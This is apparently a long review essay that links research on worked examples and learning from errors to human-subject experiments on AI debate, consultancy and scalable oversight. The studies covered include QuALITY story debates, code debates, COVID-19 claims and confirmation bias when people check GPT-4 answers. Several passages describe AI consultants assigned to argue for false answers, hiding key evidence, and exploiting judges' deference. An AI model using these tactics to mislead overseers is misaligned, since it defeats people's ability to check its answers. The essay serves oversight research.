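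The evidence for the best-designed lessons is the least tightly controlled. Studies that assigned whole classes met about 77% of the design principles on average, compared with 32% for randomized experiments in which only the order differed. In the classroom studies, the two groups often differed in other ways, such as who taught them, so it is hard to say how much of their larger effect comes from failing first and how much from the good teaching around it.

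### What the failure adds

Cognitive load researchers doubt that failing helps novices, because worked examples spare them an unguided search. They taught Year 5 children about energy-efficient lighting in two randomized experiments. In the first, with 64 children, those who had the lesson before the problems did better on questions like the ones in the lesson and equally well on less familiar ones. In the second, with 71 children and more complex material, those who had the lesson first did better on both kinds of question. Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis also found that children of this age did slightly better with instruction first, so the two sides disagree less about these results than it might seem.

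Other studies cast doubt on how much the failure itself helps. In *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (2020), Loibl, Tillema and colleagues found that merely delaying instruction did not improve students' understanding, and that instruction first was better for learning procedures. Sinha's doctoral thesis, *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), compared problem solving with other ways to prepare for a lesson, such as studying a worked example. The advantage of problem solving was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any activity that gets students thinking about the topic before the teacher explains it.

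The thesis also tested how much guidance to give during the first attempt. Some students received hints towards good solutions, some received hints towards poor ones, and some received none. Those with hints towards poor solutions seemed to gain the deepest understanding. But both groups with hints did better than the group without, so the results don't support designers simply giving less help.

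Differences in complexity explain much of the disagreement. Chen and Kalyuga (2019), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, point to element interactivity, the number of things a learner must consider together because each depends on the others. Foreign vocabulary is low in element interactivity because learners can study each word separately. The contract question is higher because the letter, the telephone call and their dates matter only in relation to one another. The question is much simpler for a lawyer, who sees a posted acceptance and an attempted withdrawal as one familiar pattern. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, also treat complexity as depending on both the material and the student's expertise, and suggest that teachers should adjust their use of investigations accordingly.

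People often remember an answer better if they produced it themselves, yet novices learn more from worked examples than from solving problems. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016), in *When instructional guidance is needed*, tested whether the same idea, element interactivity, could explain both findings. They hypothesized that producing answers helps with simple material, while examples help when there is too much to keep in mind at once.

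Teaching after the attempt is essential on either view. *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction* (Metcalfe et al., 2024) cites earlier research showing that people who get a test question wrong and receive no correction rarely answer it correctly on a retest. It also reports that students learn little when they have to discover everything for themselves, but much more when discovery is combined with feedback or worked examples. Struggle therefore seems most worthwhile for learners who know enough to make a sensible attempt, who need to understand an idea and not just apply it quickly, and who will see the correct solution afterwards.

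### Finding the mistake

The classroom task closest to judging an AI is studying erroneous examples, which are solutions that contain a mistake. A teacher might give students the AI's answer to the contract question, tell them it is wrong, and ask which step fails and why.

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 42 papers that compared studying erroneous examples with studying correct examples or solving problems. The benefit of erroneous examples was statistically significant but small (g = 0.136). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied erroneous examples would outscore about 55% of the others. The benefit was larger when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. A novice who reads a wrong step and never learns what is wrong with it may well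 remember the step but not the error.

A separate review by Dieterich and colleagues, covering 40 studies, also found that results depend heavily on prompts, feedback, difficulty and prior knowledge. UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, which summarizes the review for university teachers, warns against overwhelming novices and suggests moving on to analyzing errors as students gain expertise. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues report that even undergraduates did not benefit from adding such examples to software that teaches them to calculate with fractions.

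Some evidence suggests that errors can direct attention to the right things. In an algebra experiment, students who studied incorrect examples later solved problems better than students who studied other kinds of examples. The researchers traced this advantage to explanations that drew more on the principles behind each procedure.

Judging an AI's answer is harder than this exercise because the judge doesn't know whether it contains an error. Students who must correct an example know that it does, so they can keep looking until they find it. If an AI is right 75% of the time, three out of four searches for an error should find nothing, and a judge who finds nothing can't easily tell whether the answer is sound or the search was poor. Teachers also tend to choose mistakes that students commonly make, whereas an AI may make mistakes that no person has made before.

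### How much help to give

Designers of educational software must decide how much to help a student who gets stuck. An explanation prevents wasted time and wrong ideas, but it also takes away a chance to work something out. Researchers call this the assistance dilemma. In three studies of tutoring software, students who solved problems with the tutor's help and also studied worked examples learned more efficiently than students who only solved problems with the tutor's help. Combined with earlier work, this suggested that a moderate amount of help is best, but no theory predicted the right amount for a new topic.

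Students' performance during practice can be a misleading guide to the right amount. Bjork (2018) describes three changes that make people perform worse during practice but can prepare them better for a later test: mixing up the order of tasks, varying the conditions of practice and giving less feedback. Someone who checks ten answers in a row about posted acceptances will soon get them all right, because the same rule always applies. Someone who checks a mixture of contract questions will make more mistakes, but has to decide each time which rule applies, as the later test also requires.

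In *Learning versus performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review experiments on verbal and motor learning and conclude that performance during training is often an unreliable sign of lasting learning. People can learn without visible improvement, and gains during practice can come with little learning. Some methods have opposite effects on performance during training and on lasting learning. Trainees also often mistake good performance in practice for evidence that they have learned.

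Worked examples can lead students to overestimate how well they have learned, because a solution that is easy to follow may seem easy to reproduce. Baars, van Gog and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Effects of problem solving after worked example study on primary school children's monitoring accuracy*. Children studied worked examples and then rated how well they had learned the material. Those who solved a problem after the examples and before the rating overestimated themselves less.

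In a similar study by Baars and colleagues (2016), with 143 students aged 14 and 15, practice problems again made these ratings more accurate and also helped the students regulate their study more accurately. But scores on the final test did not differ. So attempting a problem can help people judge their own skill more accurately without improving that skill.

### From students to judges

The classroom findings suggest that a layperson who studies correct, well-explained answers about contracts should get better at judging new AI answers with the same structure, but not much better at judging others. Studying them may even make the layperson worse at judging some answers. In English law, an acceptance sent by post takes effect when it is posted, but a withdrawal of an offer takes effect only when it arrives. A layperson who has learned the rule for acceptances could easily apply it to a withdrawal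 and reject an AI's correct answer. A good test of retained competence would therefore include questions that look similar to the studied ones but need a different rule.

Detailed explanations should help laypeople more than lawyers, and might slow lawyers down or make them less accurate. To test this, an experiment would have to measure each judge's prior knowledge and report results separately for people with more and less of it. The benefit to novices might also be smaller in law than in mathematics, where most research on worked examples has been done.

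Judges who commit to a verdict before they see an explanation should later understand the reasons for correct answers better, if they know enough to make an attempt and learn the correct answer afterward. They may be no quicker or more accurate at routine checks. The evidence favors teaching general habits, such as asking which rule an answer leaves out, before judges make an attempt. A judge who accepts a wrong answer usually sees no sign of the mistake, whereas a student can see that a formula has failed when it gives three strikers the same score.

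Novices will probably gain little from practice at finding errors unless someone explains each error. The training method with the highest accuracy during assisted practice may not produce the best judges once the help is removed. Judges who feel confident after reading an AI's explanations should be able to tell how much they have learned by answering a few questions without help.

All these predictions are based on lessons in which someone knew the correct answer. Much of the efficiency of worked examples comes from students being able to trust the textbook's solution and give all their attention to learning the steps, whereas a judge has to decide whether to trust the solution at all. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a discussion of university mathematics, observes that a step-by-step explanation helps people learn when it is correct but makes an error persuasive when it isn't.

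Suppose a layperson studies 20 answers from an AI that is right 75% of the time. About five of them teach something false, and nothing marks which five. The AI's explanation in the contract example is especially misleading because it relies on a rule that is usually right. An acceptance generally binds only once the other side learns of it, but letters are an exception. Cases about telephone calls and meetings would confirm the rule for the layperson, who would then be more confident in the next wrong answer about a letter.

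Osano compares AI with pocket calculators, which many teachers once feared would destroy mathematical skill. Calculators did little damage because students had first learned the basics by hand, and because a calculator is reliable within narrow limits. Generative AI can attempt almost any part of a problem, and a novice often can't tell when it is wrong. Osano recommends that students learn to construct solutions before delegating to AI, and delegate only as much as they can check.

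Some checks need little skill. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Other checks, such as deciding whether a mathematical model suits a real situation, may require nearly as much skill as doing the work. But Osano offers an argument, not an experiment, and leaves open whether people must learn to construct solutions before they can judge them.

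Overseers could avoid part of the problem by training judges on questions whose answers experts have confirmed. The explanations would then be real worked examples, and someone could point out every error. But overseers most need help with questions that no expert has settled, and these may differ in structure from the training questions. Sweller and Cooper's students became faster and more accurate only on problems that shared the structure of their examples.

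## Debate experiments with human judges

In the classroom experiments, a teacher or a textbook supplied the right answer. The inventors of debate meant it for questions where nobody can do that, and they hoped that truth would be easier to defend than a lie. Researchers have tested this hope on people since at least 2020, when Barnes and Christiano staged debates about physics questions. Researchers need questions with known answers to score the verdicts, but they also have to make sure the judges don't know those answers. How they do this largely determines what each experiment can show.

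### Stories the judges could not read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments with QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Judges had 90 seconds to skim a text. They also read arguments for competing answers, without rebuttals in one experiment and with one round of rebuttals in the other. Neither kind of debate significantly improved their accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues suspected that these judges had learned more from skimming the text than from the arguments, so in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* they didn't let judges read it. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story, with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for one answer. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation, which the software marked as genuine.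 The judge could question the debaters, stated a probability after each round and decided when to stop. The consultants were also people and had twice as much space per turn. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Judges believed consultants who argued for the wrong answer 40% of the time. The researchers scored judges on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. By this measure, the average judge in a consultancy did worse than someone who answered "50%" at the start and stopped, mostly because of the penalty.

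One question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. A consultant argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted Pashkov saying much the same. The judge got the answer wrong. In a debate on the same question, the opponent pointed to a later scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car so that they take the blame for his scheme. The judge in the debate leaned 70% towards the wrong answer after the first round but finished 99% sure of the right one. Michael and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it is not a typical case, but it shows how an opponent can help when a consultant's quotation is genuine and the judge has no way of knowing which scene is missing.

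The researchers reviewed the wrong verdicts, about two dozen for each protocol, and noted every cause they could find. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence in 46% of the errors, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. In a third of the debate errors, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or straight after a change of mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would deal with many of these errors. But a more skilled consultant would presumably hide evidence even better.

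In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question but had AI models argue. Debates lasted three rounds, and both debates and consultancies had a limit of 900 words in total. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who can read the whole text score about 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, so judges with a debate did almost as well without access to the whole text.

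The models in this experiment wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Results from New York University suggest the same pattern for human judges. Their accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy when GPT-4 argued, compared with 84% and 74% when skilled humans argued, although neither difference between GPT-4 and the humans was significant. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

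### A gap in information, not in skill

The judges in these experiments could read as well as the debaters and lacked only the story. Each genuine quotation gave them a piece of it that they could understand at once. They were like a lawyer who has to decide the contract case without seeing the letters, and who could settle it once shown the date on the acceptance. The layperson has seen every letter but still can't decide, because they don't know what the dates mean.

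Michael and colleagues penalized judges for extra rounds because, they acknowledge, a debate without limits could reveal the entire story and close the knowledge gap completely. Short quotations can't give a judge an ability, such as following a long proof, the way they can supply missing parts of a story. The judges also had no opinions of their own to overcome, since the stories were fiction and most judges began with a confidence within five percentage points of 50%. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can locate, were not a significant problem, though a short story may leave little room for them. Kenton and colleagues later found that debate had no consistent advantage over direct answering when no text was hidden from the judge.

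### Code and people who cannot program

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how a group at New York University tried to create a gap in skill by using five judges with no programming experience. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. AI models argued for the outputs, in debates or as consultants, and the judges could search the web. The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions.

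In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy programs, judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, which used Claude 3 Opus and much harder programs, they were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies. These samples are too small to establish that consultancy is better than debate, but dishonest consultants rarely misled the judges.

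The reason was that the models were bad at lying. One program counts the sentences in a text that start with the word "I", so it returns 0 for the text "Hello world". The consultant that had to defend the answer 1 resorted to an abstract, metaphorical reading of the code, and the judge concluded that it had no real evidence. Claude often refused to defend a false answer to an easy question, or switched sides. It was more willing to defend false answers to harder questions, but the honest side then made too many mistakes.

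According to the postmortem, this is not evidence against debate, because the experiment was invalid. On this view, the experiment needed an AI that could exploit the judges' ignorance, and high accuracy in consultancy meant the group didn't have one. The group thought models not trained against lying might work, but dropped the project in that form.

That diagnosis seems right, and the judges' comments support it. Some worked through the steps of a program on their own. Others looked for contradictions, evasions and odd wording, which expose a clumsy liar but reveal nothing about the code. One judge accepted a consultant's answer because the consultant gave the same evidence each time the judge rephrased the question. Such consistency would be a poor guide with a more capable model, which could repeat a false claim just as steadily.

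Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were about the same program, an example of what a real gap in skill might look like. The program resembles the usual method for writing a number in another base, which would turn 8 into 22 in base 3. But it subtracts where the usual method divides, so it returns 222. To reach the right verdict, a judge has to notice one symbol and know what it does. The search engine didn't help much with this kind of problem. Judges seldom used it, and they sometimes searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside the program.

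### Judges with opposed beliefs

People who oversee AI will often already have opinions about the questions they judge. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. These judges rated specific claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. A general belief that masks work does not settle this claim. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, then argued both sides in a debate or one side as a consultant. The judges could ask questions over three rounds before they rated the claim again.

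Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

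The abstract reports the greatest improvement for judges with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 points for skeptics. These figures are the differences between final scores under debate and consultancy. Debate itself helped both groups about equally, by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for skeptics. The groups differed because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about 7 points and raised skeptics' accuracy by 5. Skeptics may have been harder to talk out of a right answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, 61% of skeptics kept it, compared with 40% of mainstream judges. However, a statistical test of whether the protocol's effect depended on belief was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

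The consultancy results match the worked example about contracts. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. If the same rates held for a more reliable consultant, judges with a consultant would be more accurate than judges of a debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time, but accepting the consultant's answer would then be more accurate than either. Judges with a consultant would still miss nearly two thirds of the consultant's errors, which is the stronger reason to prefer debate for oversight.

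Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate. Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates. Its accuracy was 69.8%, about the same as people's, and rose to 78.5% when it played characters with the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew about these.

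### One debate each

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It analyzes verdicts from 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. The judges were ordinary people who knew little about the subjects, and no text was hidden from them. The debater was Claude Opus 4.5, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

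People first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. Then they chose between two specific statements that fitted these beliefs, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After that, people read three rounds of debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In the debate about supersonic flights, one side cited Concorde, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

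Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

However, the debate group started behind the consultancy group and below chance, partly because more of its members held the wrong general belief and partly because those members did unusually badly on the specific question. It therefore had more mistakes to correct. The debate group finished only about 9 points ahead, and with 92 and 80 people in the two groups, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Its final score of 57.6% is also not clearly above 50%.

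Counting who changed their mind is more informative because it accounts for the starting point. Two more groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others, and both started close to 50%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
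| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with a panel that included AI | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |

Consultants corrected 41% of the people who had been wrong, about the same as the 35% corrected across the three debate groups. But consultants also misled 44% of the people who had been right, while debates misled 16%. A low starting point cannot explain this difference. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among mainstream judges, who abandoned correct answers far less often in debates. The main benefit of an opponent may be to keep people who are already right from being misled.

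Accuracy across the three debate groups combined rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is a better estimate than the 16 points in the headline result, because it comes from more people and from a starting point near chance. At 58.6%, judges are still wrong about two times in five. Some of those errors may be due to flaws in the statements they judged, which the researchers wrote themselves without having specialists check them. One statement counted as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is arguable at best.

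Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but about half their answers were wrong. Debate raised average confidence less, from 58 to 68, and confidence after a debate was some guide to accuracy. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of answers reached that level of confidence, so an overseer who accepted only those would need another way to settle most questions. People who began with little confidence seemed to gain slightly more from debate, but the difference was not significant.

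Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups do better than individuals. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted votes. The accuracy of majority verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Both gains were significant. Much of the improvement is arithmetic, because voting makes a group more accurate than its members if debate has brought them above 50%, and less accurate if it hasn't. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 43% of the time, but if each is right 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time.

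Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. After people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by 5 points. After a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance.

### AI models on the same questions

The same debates helped AI judges much less. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies. GPT-5.2 was the only one of eight models to improve significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemma 3, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

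The paper's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, but the two had different tasks. Most of the models already had the facts, and several started well above where people finished, so debate was more likely to confuse them than to inform them. Carro and colleagues tried to offset this difference by instructing models to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These changes are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps to its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

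Voting among AI judges didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model presumably tend to miss the same mistakes, so adding more copies does little to help a panel catch them.

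### Whether the judges learned anything

One group in this experiment did a task close to a test of retained competence. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group scored 50.6% on the original question before reading the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterward. The 58.4% score was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction, 95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

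Carro and colleagues nonetheless read the result as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, because the final score almost equaled the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for the difference between the groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. If nothing had carried over, the second group would have scored about 50%, and that gap of 8 points is well within the interval, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and none.

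Even full transfer would have meant only that judges had learned a fact. Someone who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can work out the answer about the crash, but that fact would not help them judge a debate about black holes.

Practice and feedback might teach a more general skill, and the researchers at New York University gave their judges plenty of both. Judges saw the right answer after every session, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The group's practical advice included asking a consultant for the lines on either side of a quotation, or describing how the story would go if the other answer were true and seeing how the consultant responds. But because the researchers wanted to make the judges as effective as possible, they gave all of them feedback and had no untrained group for comparison.

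Some of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy may reflect practice. The researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so when the regular meetings started, participants had a lot of experience with debates between people but were still getting used to consultancy. The lead was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.049), when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual judges, and this adjustment does not remove any effect of practice.

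In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 30 judges went through training, and the researchers kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. The 88% score therefore comes from judges who were both trained and selected, and the design does not separate the effects of training and selection. The five non-programmers in the code pilots had worked on the same experiment, so they already had practice judging AI arguments. The main skill they brought to the code was noticing evasion.

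Questions about stories the judges have not read would suit a proper test of whether judges learn. Knowing one story doesn't help with the next, so a judge who improves over thirty debates must have become better at judging. Researchers could tell only half the judges the right answer after each debate. Both groups would then judge a single consultant's arguments, with no opponent to point out what the consultant leaves out.

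## Experiments with hints for checking an AI's answer

Most people who check an AI's answer have no opposing AI to point out its mistakes. They can question the AI further or look things up, and the AI can suggest what to look up. Experiments on these methods resemble ordinary use more than most debate experiments do, because the AI gives its own answer instead of an assigned one.

### Talking with the AI

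*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an influential early experiment that made this kind of oversight look promising. The experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and researchers then use experts or an answer key to check how well they did.

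Participants answered two kinds of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first came from school, university and professional exams. The second came from QuALITY, the collection of questions about long texts that debate researchers also used. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the full story of about 5,000 words.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
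|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI, with its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People talking with the AI | 75% | 77% |

The AI did best when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a scoring model picked the best attempt. People who talked with the AI still scored about ten points higher.

These figures come from only four people per task. A fifth person in each group scored far higher without help (84% and 89%). Bowman and colleagues excluded both because the design requires participants who know less than the AI. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the AI fails to help.

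Participants thought they had succeeded by cross-examining the AI. On exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before asking the question itself. They also asked about each option in a fresh conversation and compared the replies. On stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation for the results on the exam questions: many participants answered what they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Conversations averaged 5.6 messages when participants went on to answer wrongly and 4.5 when they answered correctly. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model.

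By a rough calculation, deferring in this way could explain the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 57%, as these people did alone. If that person accepts the AI's answer instead of guessing, and the AI is right on 57% of those questions, the score is 43% + 0.57 × 57%, or about 75%. This assumes that the AI does as well on questions the person can't answer as on the others. It probably does somewhat worse, so cross-examination may have contributed too.

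The message counts don't settle the matter either, because people presumably send more messages about harder questions, so longer conversations could end in more wrong answers even if every message helped. On the stories, message counts had no relation to accuracy. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, and participants could check a quotation in seconds, so the improvement on the stories is better evidence that people can verify an AI's answers when checking is easy.

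People who answer the questions they know and defer to the AI on the rest can catch its errors only on those questions they know, so this strategy adds less as AI improves. The person who knows 43% of the answers scores 18 points higher than an AI that is right 57% of the time, but only about 2 points higher than one that is right 95% of the time. The 2-point gain would disappear if the AI's remaining errors were all on questions the person doesn't know.

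The experiment also showed little sign that practice with feedback made participants better at questioning the AI. They saw the correct answer after every question, but their accuracy with the AI improved by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of their work. With four people per task, the experiment was too small to rule out learning.

### Arguments for both answers

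Recchia and colleagues next ran a preliminary experiment with questions that people could not easily answer from what they already knew. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants answered one question on each subject, and the AI, GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three of the four. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct before and after talking with the AI. A tutorial taught everyone the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

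People who only talked with the AI scored 69%, significantly below the AI's own 75%. Those who also read the arguments scored 73%, which was not clearly different from either. Accepting the AI's answers would have worked at least as well as questioning it. This fits the suspicion that prior knowledge had helped Bowman and colleagues' participants, although the two experiments used different people, questions and AIs.

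Each person saw one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 people got it right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the AI had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so there was no longer an error to catch. In another 12, the person's correct answer had little to do with good judgment. For example, four people seem to have picked the opposite of the answer they meant. In the remaining 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both.

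Questioning the AI exposed its error in about one case in five. The rate may be lower with a more capable AI, because much of the success depended on the AI contradicting itself, which a better model might not do.

The arguments for both answers seemed to help most when the AI was wrong. People who had read them were more accurate in those cases (p < 0.001), with no matching loss of accuracy when the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If the two groups did equally well when the AI was right, their four-point difference in overall accuracy would mean a difference of about 16 points on the questions it got wrong.

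The arguments did not significantly change how well people's stated probabilities separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Those probabilities suggest that the arguments mainly made people more cautious. For someone who began at 50%, the average change would have raised confidence in the AI's answer to 83% without the arguments and 74% with them.

Greater caution alone could still produce the pattern in the accuracy scores. A verdict counted as correct if the person gave the right answer a probability above 50%, so it still counted if their confidence in a right answer fell from 83% to 74%. When the AI was wrong, the same caution could keep a doubtful person's probability for the right answer from falling below 50%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites decades of research on monitoring tasks in which decision aids changed people's general tendency to report a problem without improving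 their ability to detect one. If that happened here, a warning to trust the AI less might have worked as well as the arguments.

### Six questions to research

The main experiment gave people more time and let them search the web. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. The questions covered the same four subjects, with 12 on each. Experts helped adapt the law and surgery questions so that searching for their wording would not turn up the answer.

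Everyone saw a step-by-step answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The instructions said that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants also received six hints per question, each a further question to research. GPT-4 wrote the hints too, using a prompt that said the answer might be false and asked it to include anything important the answer had left out. Participants then researched for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems.

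Participants stated their probabilities before they saw the AI's answer, after they read it along with any hints, and after their research. This let the researchers separate the effect of reading the answer from the effect of checking it, and see whether research corrected people whom a wrong answer had persuaded.

Besides accuracy, they measured log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability given to an answer divided by the probability given to the other. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 75% has 1.1 and 90% has 2.2. When the probability given to the right answer rises from 60% to 90%, its log odds increase but accuracy stays the same.

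People with hints were right 73% of the time, and people without them were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19). The average log odds they gave to the right answer were 1.15 with hints and 1.31 without, equivalent to probabilities of about 76% and 79%. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.13). Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about 8 points. Its published averages and standard deviations imply that the true effect of the hints is probably between a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 1. This fairly clearly rules out a large overall benefit from these hints.

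The first 67 participants did slightly worse with hints, scoring 72% with them and 74% without (p = 0.027). For the other 39, Recchia and colleagues added a bonus of $15 for most correct answers and let people stop once further research seemed pointless. This group scored 75% with hints and 74% without. The new rules may have encouraged more careful work, but 39 people are too few to be sure that the hints affected them differently.

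Overall, the hints failed at their main purpose. When the AI was wrong, people with hints moved towards its answer as far as people without hints did, and they were not significantly more accurate. The hints did make people move less towards the AI's answer when it was right.

Ten more people answered the questions by searching the web, with no AI answer and no hints. They also averaged 73%, although with only ten people that figure could easily be off by several points. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, varying far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The best two beat all 106, and the worst two did worse than 98% of them. Seeing the AI's answers may pull people's scores towards the AI's own, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Testing this would require randomly assigning many more people to work without the AI.

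### More confident after research

On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer when they read it, and even more confident after researching it. This happened in both groups and even when the answer was wrong, despite the bonus for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favor and remember information that supports what one already believes.

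The participants' accounts show how this could happen. One person researched a medical condition, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and wrongly concluded that the AI must be right. Another used the hints to check whether the research agreed with the AI's answer, reasoning that a disagreement would be a warning sign, and found none. A third found a legal question too hard to follow and went with the AI because they thought it was usually right, which is closer to deference than to confirmation bias.

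Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find a contradiction in a wrong answer. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of each answer, and a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. When the search finds nothing, the judge should become 81% sure of the answer, and this includes the wrong answers that the search missed. But the judge's average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to 57%, because confidence in the exposed ones drops to zero.

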